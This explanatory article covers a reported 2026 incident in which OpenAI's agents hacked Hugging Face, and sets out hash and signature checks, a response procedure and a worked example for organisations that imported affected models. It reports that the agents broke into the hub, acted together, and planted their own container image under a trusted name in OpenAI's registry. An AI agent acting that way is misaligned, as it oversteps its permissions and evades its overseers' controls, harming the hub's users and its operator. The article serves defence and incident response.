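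A separate 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Users with an important model should therefore check their own copy.

They should also check incident notices again later for corrections. Hugging Face corrected its timeline within two days to make clear that the cloud company Modal had not suffered a break-in. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such corrections are not failures if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew and when.

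### What a compromised hub could do to its users

An intruder who controls a hub's servers can replace a model's weights, chat template or code for everyone who downloads it afterwards. An attacker with stolen write credentials can do the same to one account's models without breaking into the hub. An attacker with stolen read access can copy private or gated weights. A change to the hub's own download software would do the widest damage, since that software runs on users' machines whichever model they choose.

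Because the intruder may also change the hashes that the hub supplies, users need something to compare against from outside it.

| Check | Alterations that it reveals | Alterations that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| hash shown by the hub | errors in transit | any by an intruder who can edit the hub's records |
| pinned revision | new uploads from a stolen account | files swapped by someone who controls the servers |
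| the importer's own list of hashes | any since the import | any made before the import |
| hash from the developer's website or a second hub | any made only on the first hub | any made before the developer published |
| developer's signature | any made after signing | any by someone with the signing account |

Pinning protects less against a compromised hub than against a hijacked name. The revision identifier depends on the files, but the usual download program doesn't recompute it and relies on the hub to send the right files. An importer's own list takes almost no effort to make, and in July anyone who had imported a model before the 9th could have used one to get a quick answer.

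### A response procedure for importers

Finding every copy of a model can take longer than expected, even for a company that never released it. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model's derivatives. On 29 July, nine days after making the link, it shut down another version from the family, which staff had found only after the first shutdown. Every known copy was on machines that OpenAI controlled.

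An organisation that has imported an affected model can work through these steps:

1. Stop the spread. Block the model in the registry, switch off automatic copying to other sites, and save the logs before anyone deletes anything.
2. Find the copies. Search registries, caches, backups and laptops for the hash of each affected file. A hash search can't find derivatives, so look in build records for anything made from the model.
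3. Isolate the machines that loaded it. If code from the repository could have run, disconnect them but keep their disks for investigation.
4. Replace credentials from a clean machine, after the isolation, since otherwise malicious code may simply read the new ones. Include every key that the affected machines could reach. Tech Jacks Solutions advises testing afterwards that the old ones no longer work.
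5. Compare the files with a trusted copy, to learn whether the weights, template or code changed.
6. Replace the model. Rebuild any machine that ran malicious code from a clean system image, then install the verified files and remake the derivatives.
7. Notify everyone who received a copy, as well as the developer and the hub. If personal data leaked, EU law normally gives the company 72 hours to tell the regulator. Tech Jacks Solutions also recommends watching for 30 days for connections to the attacker's known addresses.

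If the model is unlawful but unaltered, the company can skip the comparison and the credentials, and a lawyer should decide whether it may keep a sealed copy as evidence.

### A worked example with three clusters

Suppose a company imports a model with 70 billion parameters from a hub on a Saturday, and the hub later announces that an intruder altered the model that weekend. By then the company has made two derivatives, a small adapter for writing customer letters and a 4-bit GGUF version.

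| | Frankfurt | Virginia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 140 GB | running, custom code allowed | running, custom code refused | stored, never loaded |
| Adapter | running | – | – |
| GGUF version, 39 GB | – | running | running |

A search by hash finds the three copies of the original. The other three files have different hashes, so engineers find them only through the build records, which list the original as their source.

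The developer's signed manifest then shows that one weight file differs and that somebody added a program file. That program probably ran in Frankfurt, so the company disconnects the cluster there, rebuilds it and replaces every credential its machines could read. The machine that made the GGUF version needs the same treatment if its conversion software allowed custom code. The Virginia site blocked the code and the Singapore site never loaded the original version, so both need only new files, unless investigators find that the intruder used Frankfurt's credentials to reach them.

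Both GGUF copies contain the altered weights, and the company has to convert the clean original again. The adapter is less obvious. The intruder never touched its numbers, but the company trained it on top of altered weights, so it should retrain the adapter on the clean model. Sending the large files again takes about an hour at 1 Gbit/s, one after another:

(3 × 140 GB + 2 × 39 GB) × 8 ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 3,984 seconds

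Rebuilding Frankfurt and testing the new derivatives will take days. The registry's log also shows that a customer in Osaka downloaded the GGUF version on the Tuesday. The company can warn the customer and ask them to delete the copy, but it can't check whether they have.

### Depending on one hub

More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), so a failure there would affect many organisations at once. Huang, who heads NVIDIA, promised that after the purchase the hub would stay open to every model builder and that users wouldn't need NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA has good reason to keep that promise, because free models help it sell chips, but users who rely on the promise have no say if the policy changes.

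The alternatives are affordable. Two hundred models of 140 GB each take up 28 TB, which costs about $560 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte, a typical cloud price. Staff time to approve, update and withdraw models will cost far more. A second public hub requires little of the developer beyond keeping both accounts in sync, and it gives users another set of hashes to compare.

A hub that everyone depends on is a single point of failure, but closing a model's page there stops most new downloads. Each additional registry, mirror or hub takes away some control over copies, because one more operator has to hear about a withdrawal and act on it.

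Attackers can also target a company's own registry. In July, the agents got OpenAI's internal registry to store their own container image under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that another job had used it. A machine that requested the trusted image by its digest and checked the download against that digest would have rejected the substitute.
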